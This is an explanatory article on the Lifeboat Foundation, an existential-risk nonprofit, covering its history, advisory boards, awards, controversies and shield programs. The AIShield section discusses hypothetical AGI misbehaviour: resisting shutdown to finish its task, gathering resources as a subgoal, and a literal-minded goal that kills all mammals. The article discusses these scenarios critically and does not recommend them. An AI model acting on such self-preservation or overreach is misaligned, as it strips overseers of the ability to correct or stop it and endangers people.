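# The Lifeboat Foundation: its advisory boards, programs, money and place among existential-risk organizations

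## What is the Lifeboat Foundation, and where did it come from?

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small American nonprofit organization that aims to help humanity survive existential risks. Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur, founded it in Nevada in 2002 and remains its president. The foundation works mostly through its website, where it lists more than 3,000 people on its advisory boards and publishes what it calls shield programs, each a proposal for defending against one kind of threat, such as engineered viruses or asteroids. It has 501(c)(3) status, a US federal tax exemption for charities that lets donors deduct their gifts.

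An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. In a 2013 conversation with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Seth Baum, who directed a small research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, distinguished two common definitions. One covers only extinction, while the other, used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also includes events that would greatly reduce what humanity and its descendants could achieve. Both appear in the notes to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014). Lifeboat leaned toward the narrower definition in its early years. It concentrated on dangers that could wipe out all life, according to an October 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*.

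The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* gives its mission as encouraging science while helping humanity survive the misuse of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics or AI "as we move towards the Singularity". The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The foundation mainly wants to speed up defensive technology, because it considers slowing down dangerous technology "usually not feasible". Where restraint looks feasible, it favors relinquishment, which means choosing not to develop or publish a dangerous technology. Its usual example is the genetic recipe of the 1918 influenza virus, which it thinks the US government should not have put on the internet. It sees self-sustaining space colonies as a backup in case the defenses fail.

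In its FAQ, the Lifeboat Foundation argues for space colonies rather than refuges on an island or the sea floor because grey goo could reach anything inside the biosphere. Grey goo refers to hypothetical self-replicating machines that consume the biosphere. They might come out of molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with tiny machines, which the foundation thought possible by 2020 or sooner. The foundation also argues that the Earth would need security "six million times as strict" as a space colony's to have the same chance of survival. The FAQ doesn't explain how it arrived at this figure, but dividing a world population of six billion by 1,000, the number of residents Klien planned for each of his space vehicles, gives six million.

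That sum is based on the assumptions that danger is proportional to the number of people who might misuse a technology and that a colony which destroys itself harms no other. It also leaves out cost. Baum told Open Philanthropy that the general consensus was that grain stores or bunkers on Earth would probably be a cheaper form of protection than putting more people in space, at least for some decades. Lifeboat also supports bunkers, although it warns in the same FAQ that no place on the Earth's surface will offer sanctuary.

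### Eric Klien and the ideas of 2002

Klien came from business and libertarian politics. According to his own biography in Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, he worked for a maker of stock-analysis software, made enough in the stock market to retire in 1991, and moved to Las Vegas. He has been a cryonicist since 1989. Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He is also a transhumanist, someone who believes people should use technology to extend human lifespans and abilities. He told the website I Am Transhuman, in *Eric Klien*, that his reason is that "a world with aging is unacceptable to me."

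In 1993 Klien founded the Atlantis Project, a plan for an independent floating city in the Caribbean called Oceania, out of reach of existing governments. It attracted press coverage in several countries, but nobody built the city. The Independent reported that Wayne Gramlich, an engineer who later helped start the seasteading movement for settlements at sea, found the project online and took its approach as a warning sign. Gramlich's own rule was that the technology has to come before the politics. Klien's first plan for Lifeboat resembled Oceania in that it also called for new settlements that would write their own laws.

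An older biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, cites the September 11 attacks as his motive for starting an organization for "the preservation of human life, against all odds". He ran a web-hosting company, Colossus, from 1995 until October 2005, when he sold it to work on Lifeboat full time, so the foundation was his side project for about three years. These dates all come from Klien's own organization.

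The attacks had shown what a small group could do with ordinary tools, and several writers were already asking what more advanced technology might make possible. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us," published in *Wired* in 2000, Sun Microsystems cofounder Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could enable individuals to cause mass destruction, and argued for giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Bostrom's 2002 paper defined and classified existential risks, making them a subject of study in their own right. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Hour* in 2003, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

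Lifeboat borrowed from all four. It warned about the same three technologies as Joy. In 2006, Wikipedia attributed to it the ethical premise that lowering the chance of extinction does more good than any other activity. That premise is close to Bostrom's, and the article quoted him in support. The foundation's remedies were closer to those of Kurzweil, who trusted faster defenses more than broad bans. It backed his proposal that Congress prohibit US government websites from publishing sensitive data on virulent genomes.

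The Lifeboat Foundation relied on the opinions of well-known people to gauge the size of the danger. It cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Specialists have been wary of such figures. Baum told Open Philanthropy that Rees's estimate, a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, was sensitive to many poorly understood details. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, pointed out a selection effect in which people who think the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

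### From an ark to a list of dangers

In its early years, the Lifeboat Foundation focused on getting people off the Earth. *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets*, an undated report from those years in the University of South Florida student newspaper The Oracle, describes Klien's plan to take "safe" individuals into space in vehicles called arks. Each ark would hold 1,000 residents and 500 guests. Passengers would be screened intensively to keep out terrorists and killers, and colonists with access to dangerous technologies would take psychological tests. Klien thought take-off unlikely before 2020, and cited a prediction that terrorists might release biological weapons in as little as three years. An attack could therefore come well before the first ark left, which is a practical reason for an organization to take an interest in defenses as well.

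By October 2006 it had done so. Wikipedia at the time described work on antiviral methods and on defenses against nanotechnology, with space colonies as the fallback. It sorted the foundation's programs into those that would assess risks, "shields" that would stop them and "preservers" that would help people survive a catastrophe. Programs against AI and particle-accelerator accidents were still "in the works", although the mission statement already mentioned AI.

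Space became prominent again at Lifeboat when it absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization (ARC). The journalist William E. Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro, both of New York University, had founded ARC independently of Klien. Burrows (2001), in *An Alliance to Rescue Civilization*, presented the idea to a space-manufacturing conference as a long-range strategy for using space to protect mankind, a year before Lifeboat existed. The alliance wanted a staffed station on the Moon that would keep DNA samples of all life on Earth and a compendium of all human knowledge. After a catastrophe, the crew would also start a new population, using fertility treatments and frozen eggs and sperm. This description comes from a *New York Times* article that Shapiro's page in Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* quotes at length. The article described the alliance's leaders as "far from the lunatic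 fringe". Besides the two professors, they included Ray Erikson, who ran an aerospace firm, and Steven M. Wolfe, a former congressional aide who had drafted the Space Settlement Act of 1988.

The merger appears to have taken place between August 2006 and early February 2007. The Kurzweil Library's *Life After Earth* (2006), a summary of the *Times* article from August 1 of that year, presents ARC as a separate group. On February 2, 2007, the space writer Paul Gilster described it as "now a part of the Lifeboat Foundation" in Centauri Dreams' *Darwin and Luna* (2007). Gilster was discussing an article in that day's *Wall Street Journal*, in which Burrows argued that humanity's survival was the overriding reason to build a lunar base, ahead of adventure and mining. The merger brought Lifeboat a worked-out plan and people with established careers. The lunar archive remained a proposal, and none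 of the twelve programs on Lifeboat's home page in January 2026 carries the alliance's name.

In 2007, Klien may have cared more about building refuges than the mission statement suggests. That August he wrote a guest post for *Atlas Shrugs*, the blog of the political commentator Pamela Geller, about what he called the "Religion of Science", which in his view no extraterrestrial civilization had survived. He wanted self-sustaining colonies so that "at least SOME people" would outlive it. He also explained that the mission statement opens by encouraging scientific advancement as a "Trojan Horse meme" to help him gather resources for the refuges. This is the founder's own explanation of the opening, but he may have tailored it to Geller's readers, and a single blog post is thin evidence of what anyone else at the foundation wanted.

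### People in common with the Singularity Institute

The foundation's FAQ recommends Friendly AI "as proposed by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence"; the foundation had no remedy of its own for AI. Friendly AI was the institute's term for an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, designed to benefit humanity. The institute was a nonprofit that started in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. By about 2005 its focus had shifted to managing the risks of AI, and in 2013 it took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

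The two groups also shared people. In October 2006, Lifeboat's fundraising director was the science writer Michael Anissimov, and its director of long-term strategy was Michael Vassar, who had a biochemistry degree and an MBA. Vassar wrote the foundation's NanoShield proposal with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, according to Vassar's page in Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, and raised a $200,000 challenge grant for the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2007. The same page says he supported the institute's Friendly AI proposal but had doubts about how realistic it was. By February 2009 he was the institute's president, as he announced in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), and he held the post until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*.

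In *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, Socrates (2010) introduced Anissimov to podcast listeners as both the Singularity Institute's media director and Lifeboat's fundraising director for North America. Anissimov also helped organize the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a wiki entry by Anissimov himself, Grognor and PeerInfinity.

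The overlap is good evidence that Lifeboat belonged to the same transhumanist circle as the institute in the years when few other groups worked on these risks, but it doesn't show that the two did joint research or that the connection affected the institute's work. In his 2009 announcement, Vassar listed the organizations and forums through which he had pursued the safety of new technology. He did not include Lifeboat, even though he mentioned an analysis of molecular manufacturing that he had written with Freitas, apparently the one behind NanoShield.

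### Press attention and a more crowded field

Journalists began to notice that circle around 2010. In July of that year, Ashlee Vance wrote about Lifeboat for *The New York Times* and quoted Sonia Arrison, a writer on its advisory board, who called it "basically a Website". Vance wrote about it again in December 2011, in "Guardians of the Apocalypse" for *Bloomberg Businessweek*. That article covered more than Lifeboat. Readers of the forum LessWrong discussed it as coverage of the Singularity Institute, in a thread titled *singinst bloomberg coverage link*, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed an interview for an accompanying segment. *Fast Company* and *Salon* ran pieces that discussed Lifeboat between 2011 and 2013, and a *New York Times* article about the film *Ex Machina* mentioned it in May 2015.

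By then, universities and large donors were entering the field. In February 2014 Open Philanthropy, later one of the field's largest funders, listed Lifeboat among seven organizations that worked on global catastrophic risks as a whole. The others were the Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Baum's institute, MIRI, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and the Global Challenges Foundation. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were the largest, with about $1.1 million a year each.

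Open Philanthropy's staff called the investigation behind that list "rather cursory" and based it mainly on conversations with two people. Baum named Lifeboat, but Shulman, asked about the same community, named five organizations and left it out. The staff also wrote that they had no strong understanding of the groups' track records, so the list shows which groups were present in the field but does not assess their work. The investigation mentions no grant to Lifeboat, though a survey of a field would not necessarily mention one.

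The foundation's later partnerships were mostly with space advocates and futurists. In February 2015 it joined the Alliance for Space Development, as did the Mars Society, Tea Party in Space and six other groups. The National Space Society and the Space Frontier Foundation had founded the alliance. NASA Watch's *Alliance for Space Development Revealed (Yawn)* (2015) mocked it: "Truly an alliance of the giants." Ten years later Lifeboat was a partner in World Futures Day, a 24-hour online conversation sponsored each March by the Millennium Project, a futures-research network.

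The Lifeboat Foundation was still active in 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years. In the accompanying summary, it reported that it had rebuilt its website, was preparing a new edition of its anthology, and had supported many conferences, most of them events where members of its boards spoke. Much of its news was about new board members, including nine of the thirteen items it posted between December 14, 2024 and January 1, 2025.

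In 2026 the foundation came out against halting AI development, the opposite position to that of its old allies. Its *AI Doom Calculator* is a web page based on *If Nobody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a book credited to Sean Hastings and the AI model Grok 4.2. The title inverts *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a halt. Users set their own probabilities and compare the risk of pausing work on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with the risk of building it openly. With the page's own settings, the chance of doom is 99.87 percent with a pause and 17.60 percent without one.

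Most of that gap comes from the assumptions. In the calculator, a pause leaves twelve secret laboratories, each with a 38 percent chance of causing doom, and all twelve must make their systems safe. The chance that they all do is 0.62 to the twelfth power, or about 0.3 percent. In the open world, the risk per laboratory is only 8 percent, and laboratories share what they learn, so one success among the open laboratories can protect everybody. If a pause left two laboratories at 8 percent each, the same multiplication would put the danger from AI at about 15 percent, not far from the 9.7 percent the page gives for open development. The foundation considers fewer than ten laboratories under a pause "very unrealistic", because it expects enforcement to drive the work into militaries and countries that refuse to comply. Its home page still recommended MIRI's Friendly AI proposal in January 2026.

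## Who sits on its advisory boards, and what do they do?

People join the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory boards by invitation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described receiving an emailed invitation from Eric Klien in his 2005 blog post *Missing the boat*. The foundation also invited Christian Munthe, a professor of practical philosophy, "as an expert on ethics", according to the University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*. Neither account mentions an application, an interview or a term of office. New members get a biography page on the foundation's website and often a news item. Some employers publish their own news items, as Elon University did with *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board* when the communications professor joined the board for futurists.

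The advisory boards' existing members were a large part of their appeal, so each acceptance made the next invitation more attractive, while requiring almost nothing of the foundation or the new member. When the novelist Robert J. Sawyer (2006) announced in *Scientific Advisory Board* that he was joining, he was pleased to be in the company of Ray Kurzweil, the science fiction writers David Brin and Gregory Benford, and two Nobel laureates. A month later Metamagician3000, a blogger at Monash University in Australia, also accepted an invitation and felt humbled by the other members, listing Sawyer among them.

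Each board covers a different subject. The Lifeboat Foundation (2011) reported 38 boards in November 2011, including Human Trajectories, Particle Physics and Space Settlement. In 2013, the wiki SourceWatch described a Human-Nonhuman Relationship Board that dealt with planetary conditions affecting other species. One person can sit on several boards. Jason Batt, who writes about technology and mythology, sits on four, including Religion & Spirituality, according to his Lifeboat Foundation page.

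The foundation called the whole body its Scientific Advisory Board until at least January 2008, and its Advisory Board by August 2011. The shorter name fits the membership better. Munthe's fellow ethicists included Peter Singer and Arthur Caplan. In *Spies Like Us—Or Not*, an item for the magazine *Nonprofit Quarterly*, Rick Cohen (2010) also found the actor Ed Begley Jr., the conservative commentator James Pinkerton and the futurist known as R.U. Sirius.

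### How many members, and how many laureates

Wikipedia gave the number of members as 221 in October 2006. The Lifeboat Foundation (2008) announced its 500th member in January 2008, Martine Rothblatt, who founded the drug company United Therapeutics. It announced the law professor John McGinnis as the 1,500th in August 2011, and Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, became the 1,600th three months later. Each of these round numbers went to someone with many achievements, so the foundation may have chosen the order.

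The Lifeboat Foundation now has more than 3,000 members. It added about 275 a year between January 2008 and August 2011. Since then it has averaged closer to 100 a year, unless the actual total is well above 3,000.

The total may also include people who have died. The foundation moves deceased members to its Advisory Memorial Board, which lists William Burrows, who cofounded the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, and two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Clive Granger. The foundation still counts Kahneman and Granger among the five Nobel laureates it claims. The other three are the writer Wole Soyinka, the biologist Richard Roberts and the economist Eric Maskin.

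Frank Wilczek, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, is not one of the five. Sawyer named him as a fellow member in March 2006, and Wikipedia still listed him that October. The January 2008 announcement lists Granger, Maskin and Soyinka but omits him without explanation. He had probably left by then. A press release need not name every member, but the foundation is unlikely to have left out a living laureate when it counts those who have died.

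### What members do

The foundation expects its boards to do more than advise. In its 2011 announcements, it argued that most organizations' advisory boards are too small for this, while its own "provides action as well as words". Members had developed programs, written reports, given money, posted on the blog, made educational videos, organized events, joined the staff and commented on matters "from web design to grant proposals". This work appears to be voluntary. The foundation didn't say in the announcements how many members took part, and a few dozen could have done all of it.

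Other requests are similarly open-ended. The Lifeboat Foundation set up a space on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, where members could work together on material for its website. It says it opened a discussion forum to board members and to people who pay for "Executive Class" membership or above. More recently, it asked for stories and articles for its next book and promoted board members' books on its site, which gives authors a practical reason to belong.

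The Lifeboat Foundation created a public mailing list so that people on different boards could interact, and it gives some idea of how much they talk to one another. The list holds 40 conversations. The latest 30, from July 2019 to November 2025, contain 86 messages, or a little more than one a month. Sixteen of those 30 conversations consist of a single message. One member, Victor Motti, started eleven of the 30.

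Most posts on the list are announcements. Members advertised cryonics webinars, a futures magazine and a discount on flights to a longevity conference. In February 2023 somebody asked whether the foundation had "any sizable constituencies" that saw the benefit of thinking about strategies for human survival, but nobody replied on the list.

Two conversations account for 37 of the 86 messages. The longer one began in November 2025 with Sheila's *Panel Recording* (2025), which shared a video of a panel on AI and human evolution that her organization, Human Energy, had held in San Francisco. The other, from 2019, was about films about AI. Many of the subject boards have their own lists or forums, so the general list doesn't include all of the members' discussion. But it is the only place meant for all the members, and very few of them use it.

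### Scott Aaronson's refusal

Aaronson gave Klien three reasons for declining. He was skeptical of predictions about specific future technologies, especially those a science fiction writer would imagine, and he thought the risk from grey goo was small. He doubted that anyone could say with confidence which precautions would work against such unlikely events. He also considered climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation more pressing.

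His skepticism about grey goo has held up so far, since molecular manufacturing has not arrived. Resemblance to science fiction is a good reason to distrust the details of a story, since every added detail makes the story less likely, but it doesn't justify dismissing the general danger. Novelists wrote about thinking machines long before anyone built a useful one. Even a small chance of extinction could deserve attention if people could reduce it, so a lot depends on the second reason.

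Aaronson gave an example in which launching a space ark alerts hostile aliens to humanity's existence. Their warships besiege the Earth, and the only weapon that could destroy them is grey goo, which humanity has outlawed as a precaution. Aaronson said he had no idea whether this was more or less likely than the scenarios that worried Klien. A safeguard is worth having if the chance that it helps, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than the chance that it backfires, multiplied by the harm it would cause. If nobody can estimate these quantities, nobody can tell whether the safeguard lowers or raises the risk.

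This is a strong objection to an ark built as insurance against grey goo. The alien story requires a long chain of unlikely events, but so does the case for the ark. The machines must be possible, escape and consume the whole biosphere, and the ark must work and stay out of their reach. There is no record of similar events by which to judge either chain.

The objection is much weaker against other things the foundation supports. Vaccines have stopped epidemics, so faster ways of making them would probably help regardless of the odds of an engineered plague. Craters give some idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. If Aaronson's reasoning applied to every rare disaster, it would rule out looking for asteroids too.

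A more realistic version of the same objection, that research on defenses can also teach an attacker, is harder to answer. Somebody who works out how to stop a self-replicating machine will learn a good deal about how to build one. The foundation has the same worry about publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. To justify its general policy of speeding up defensive technology, it therefore has to argue case by case that the defender gains more than the attacker.

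One of the blog's readers, playing devil's advocate, answered the third reason by arguing that an ark would presumably also protect people from climate change and nuclear war, so it didn't matter much which danger was most pressing. The reader added that the number of humans who will ever live depends mostly on whether they settle other planets. On Earth they could last until the Sun burns out in about five billion years, while a species spread through the universe might last a trillion.

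Aaronson replied that he had thought of this, but that one also has to consider how unlikely anyone is to build a working ark. He mentioned the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona, and the lack of interest in a permanent settlement in Antarctica, which would be far easier than one in space. He then returned to his second reason, that he could not compare the chance of a working ark with the chance that its antimatter engine would malfunction at launch and destroy the Earth.

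The reply's examples of Biosphere 2 and Antarctica are more convincing than its objection to the antimatter engine, since the builders could choose a different engine. The two examples point to a practical obstacle that remains whatever the danger, and they support building cheaper refuges on Earth instead. Another reader pointed out that intelligent machines could chase the ark if they wanted to catch it. The ark might therefore be useless against hostile AI, even if it protected people from many other dangers.

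### Donald Heathfield and Pamela Geller

Klien's early plan for the arks included intensive screening of passengers. Two cases suggest that the advisory boards had nothing comparable.

On June 27, 2010, the FBI arrested a network of Russian agents in the United States, including Donald Heathfield of Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose real name was Andrey Bezrukov. Cohen reported that Heathfield had been on one of Lifeboat's advisory boards. According to his Lifeboat biography, he had invented "Future Map", a continuously updated picture of coming events for an organization or a country. The foundation had apparently deleted the biography by July 7.

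An ordinary background check might well have missed him. The FBI had watched the network for more than a decade without revealing it, according to The Moscow Times' *Returned Spies Look to Change Identities*. The newspaper also reported that he had tried to get Strategic Forecasting, a private security think tank, to install software. He evidently wanted contact with organizations that study risk, and a biography alongside those of Nobel laureates would have helped him pass as a futurist. Cohen found the affair funny and wrote that "we may not have all that much to fear" if this was how the spies planned to infiltrate American society.

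Geller's case was different because her views were public. The *Factsheet* from the Bridge Initiative, a Georgetown University research project, describes her as one of the country's most prominent anti-Muslim activists. She was a leading opponent of a planned Islamic center near the World Trade Center site in 2010, and the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremism, classes two organizations she founded as hate groups. Klien had written a guest post for her blog in 2007, so he must have known who she was.

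The AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked the connection in a 2011 article and also called the foundation "spectacularly ineffectual". As far as he could see, a few people occasionally argued on its discussion list, nothing happened on its boards, and its real achievements were raising money and giving Klien a high profile.

Loosemore's article drew on the "Trojan Horse" passage attributed to Klien's guest post. At least one reader doubted that Klien wrote the passage. That reader had found a 2007 post on Geller's blog in which Klien discussed the "Religion of Science" without mentioning a Trojan horse. The passage is therefore poor evidence of Klien's motives. The complaint about inactivity doesn't depend on it, and later traffic on the general mailing list gives that complaint some support.

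In 2015 Harry Bentham, a member of the futurists' board, protested on the religion website Beliefnet after reading a call for members to quit. He argued that people who denounce Islam as a threat to civilization could not help steer humanity away from disaster, and he considered asking Klien to remove Geller. He also wrote that the foundation "hasn't actually produced any useful research". He stayed, though, having made useful contacts through the foundation, including the novelist J. M. Porup, and said he wouldn't leave other futurist organizations over political differences either.

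Geller was thus still a member four years after Loosemore's article. The foundation had taken down Heathfield's page within about ten days of his arrest, which suggests that it could remove people quickly when it wanted to. Bentham chose to stay on the list even though he thought the foundation had produced nothing useful, so a long list of members is weak evidence of support for it.

### The Guardian Award

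The Lifeboat Foundation gives its Guardian Award each year to a scientist or public figure who has warned of future dangers and encouraged measures to prevent them, according to the foundation's *Jerome C. Glenn* (2023). It can announce an award without the recipient's agreement, whereas a well-known person has to accept an invitation to join a board. The announcements for 2022 to 2025 don't name judges or describe a nomination process.

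The award dates back to at least 2005, when the Lifeboat Foundation honored Kurzweil, who was already on the board, for his concern about bioterrorism (*2005 Guardian Award*, 2005). Another board member, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, shared the 2006 award with Bill Joy (Lifeboat Foundation, 2006). In 2007 the foundation chose James Martin, the donor behind the Future of Humanity Institute.

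Later winners were often far more famous than the foundation. The foundation gave Stephen Hawking the 2008 award for warning that it was unsafe for all of humanity to live on one planet. Elon Musk won in 2014, when the foundation cited his warnings about AI and his work on space travel, electric cars and solar energy. Bill Gates won in 2015, and the foundation quoted his concern about superintelligence. The foundation said it gave Jeff Bezos the 2018 award mainly for his work on space exploration.

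The 2022 award went jointly to Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Glenn wanted the United Nations to open an office to coordinate research on preventing human extinction, which fits the criterion. The foundation justified including Zelenskyy by referring to "country existential risks". That stretches the term, since losing one country, however terrible, would not end humanity's future.

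Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, shared the 2023 award with his former student Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2023 Guardian Award* (2023) says both had taken "personal financial hits" to improve humanity's chances of surviving AGI. The 2024 winners were Steve Mann, an inventor who promotes sousveillance, or monitoring by ordinary citizens, and Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR. The foundation's *2024 Guardian Award Winners bring Sousveillance and Ethical Gene Editing to Humanity* (2024) quotes Doudna at length, but only from her book and a magazine profile. It also notes that Hinton won a Nobel Prize within a year of winning "our prestigious award".

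Some winners have acknowledged the award. Glenn's organization, The Millennium Project, did so the day after the foundation's post, in *Lifeboat Foundation Guardian Award 2022 shared by Glenn and Zelenskyy* (2023). Freitas's biography at the cryonics organization Alcor lists his 2006 award alongside his other prizes and publications. Both men have other ties to the foundation, so their acknowledgments are weak evidence that people without such ties value the award.

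The most recent Guardian Award, for 2025, went to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. The foundation could still announce a 2026 award, since it announced those for 2008, 2018 and 2022 in the first days of the next January. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award* (2025) credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011 and mentions that he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. The foundation came out against a pause the following year, with its AI Doom Calculator.

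## What do its programs propose against AI and other dangers?

A Lifeboat Foundation program is in practice a report on a web page, signed by a few board members, with an email address for suggestions. In January 2026 the foundation's home page listed twelve programs. They cover AI, asteroids, biological weapons, nanotechnology, attacks on the internet, aging, bunkers, space habitats and the freedom of scientists. The NanoShield report has a version number, 0.90.2.13, of the kind used for unfinished software.

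### AIShield

The foundation's defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI. *AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, points to MIRI's proposal for building it. It adds that designers should give AGIs empathy "so they feel our pain and share our hopes", but doesn't explain how they would do this.

Bach and colleagues' advice to donate to MIRI is out of date. They write that every dollar spent on creating Friendly AI could benefit an almost uncountable number of intelligent beings. But Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who proposed Friendly AI in the early 2000s, now argues for a halt to the race toward superintelligence, and as of 2026 MIRI also wants development to stop.

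Bach and colleagues doubt that the first AGI will be friendly, because most developers aren't aiming for Friendly AI. They also think self-awareness might appear by accident, for instance when complex systems interact on the internet. They therefore recommend giving AGIs the same rights as humans, regularly asking advanced systems whether they show signs of self-awareness, and treating farm animals better to set an example for AGIs. They argue that people who deny AGIs rights can expect less generosity from them once AGIs have overtaken humans.

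This assumes that an AGI would return favors. Humans do so partly because they evolved a sense of fairness and partly because they can hurt one another, and a much more capable machine might lack both reasons. Equal rights would also be hard to apply to software that can copy itself, since a thousand copies could claim a thousand votes. Bach and colleagues' worry about cruelty is a better argument, because if a machine can suffer, mistreating it is wrong whether or not it returns kindness. But asking a machine whether it suffers is a poor test, because a system that learned from human writing can talk about feelings without having any.

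They describe three ways an AGI could do great harm. Its makers might give it malevolent goals, it might rebel for human-like reasons, or it might cause a disaster while pursuing a goal that looked harmless. Their example of the last is an AGI ordered to eradicate malaria that does so by eradicating all mammals. Because the order mentions only malaria, this satisfies it as well as a good vaccine would. They also imagine Plato instructing an AGI to create the perfect Platonic society and preserve it forever. The AGI would follow his instructions correctly and Plato would be pleased, but people would lose all the moral and social progress made since his time.

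Bach and colleagues call such unintended consequences the most important of the three risks and complain that they have received too little research. Yet they also write that "the main focus today" should be on people who deliberately give an AGI malevolent goals, a risk they have just called relatively easy to understand and manage. They reason that warnings from Elon Musk and others have already drawn attention to rogue AGI, as worries about the Y2K bug helped prevent trouble in 2000. This doesn't explain why a problem they consider neglected should come second.

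Their treatment of self-preservation is also hard to follow. They dismiss most stories about rogue AI, arguing that aggression, jealousy and "ruthless self-preservation" come from human evolution and that designers would have no reason to include them. They make exceptions for cyborgs and computer simulations of the human brain. But they later write that any AGI will tend to develop dangerous subgoals unless something prevents it, because surviving and gathering resources would help it achieve almost any main goal.

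Both statements can be true. An AGI that is trying to end malaria doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off. It only needs to work out that it couldn't then finish the job. But this makes the dismissal of rogue AI much less reassuring, because anyone trying to shut the machine down faces much the same resistance whether it wants to live for its own sake or for the sake of its task.

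The call for empathy has a similar problem, since empathy is a human emotion too, and Bach and colleagues describe human emotions and drives as "pointless and dangerous features" in an AGI. A designer might conceivably include empathy and leave out aggression, but that is difficult, and they don't discuss it. They also worry that lifelike robots could replace human company until the population collapses, and suggest laws against giving robots certain human-like characteristics. A machine that felt people's pain and shared their hopes might increase that risk, because it would be very good company.

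The rest of *AIShield* is mostly open questions. Robots might mine and farm so efficiently that they ruin the environment, or leave people with so little to do that the human species deteriorates. Robot soldiers might destroy the side that built them. Bach and colleagues admit that they have no solutions to most of these problems and that nobody can assign probabilities to dangers after the singularity, although the foundation's 2026 AI Doom Calculator gives such probabilities to two decimal places.

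### NanoShield and the foundation's forecasts

NanoShield, a 2006 plan by Michael Vassar and Robert Freitas, describes what the Lifeboat Foundation calls an "immune system". Sensors around the world would detect dangerous nanomachines, and responders would stop them. The engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* popularized molecular manufacturing, had already proposed a similar "active shield". The foundation considers NanoShield more sophisticated because it adds non-specific immunity to the specific immunity in Drexler's proposal.

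The terms come from biology. Antibodies are specific, because each kind recognizes a particular intruder, while skin and fever are non-specific, because they work against many kinds. A non-specific defense against nanomachines could presumably slow a type nobody had seen before, which matters if the machines multiply faster than people can study them. But it would also be more likely than a specific one to attack something harmless.

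Freitas had studied the threat itself in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" is his word for machines eating the ecosystem. The limits he found on its speed include the supply of energy and chemical elements, how fast the machines can spread, and waste heat. He estimated that they would need about 100 megajoules to process each kilogram of matter. That energy ends up as heat, so a fast-growing swarm would be easier to detect than a slow one.

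In *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*, Anders Sandberg (1997) answered a question from Nick Bostrom about active shields, which he thought were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. He compared them to natural immune systems, which do a fairly good job but use a lot of energy. An animal species can survive the failure of many individual immune systems, but there is only one biosphere, so a single failure of the shield could be fatal.

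The foundation concedes that the shield could become a disaster. Its owners might use it to oppress everyone else, and a software bug or a hacker might turn it against the people it protects. These are serious objections, because a system that can find and destroy machines anywhere has enormous power even if no attack comes. The foundation's FAQ doesn't suggest who should own the shield or how to restrain them.

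In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas asked for $30,000 to study whether diamond-based replicators could work at room temperature. The study might have shown that part of the shield was unnecessary. His calculations suggested that the reactions for building diamond atom by atom were very reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but that unwanted reactions might put atoms in the wrong place at room temperature, about 300 kelvin. A microscopic replicator has no room for spare production lines or for checking each step, so enough errors would stop it from copying itself. A desktop factory could avoid the problem with a small refrigerator.

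The foundation opened a fund for this study in January 2008. Its spokesman, Philippe Van Nedervelde, admitted in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) that it would not be paying for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms in the near future". A favorable result would have been reassuring about grey goo made of diamond, but it would not have covered what the foundation calls green goo. Green goo uses the chemistry of living things, which already copy themselves at room temperature.

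The foundation's FAQ said molecular manufacturing might be possible by 2020 or sooner. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes a factory in which tiny devices would guide reactive molecules into place according to a data file, as a 3D printer does with plastic. Nobody has built such a factory. The FAQ also backed a plan by the B612 Foundation, a group concerned with asteroid impacts, to change an asteroid's orbit by 2015. NASA changed the orbit of an asteroid in 2022.

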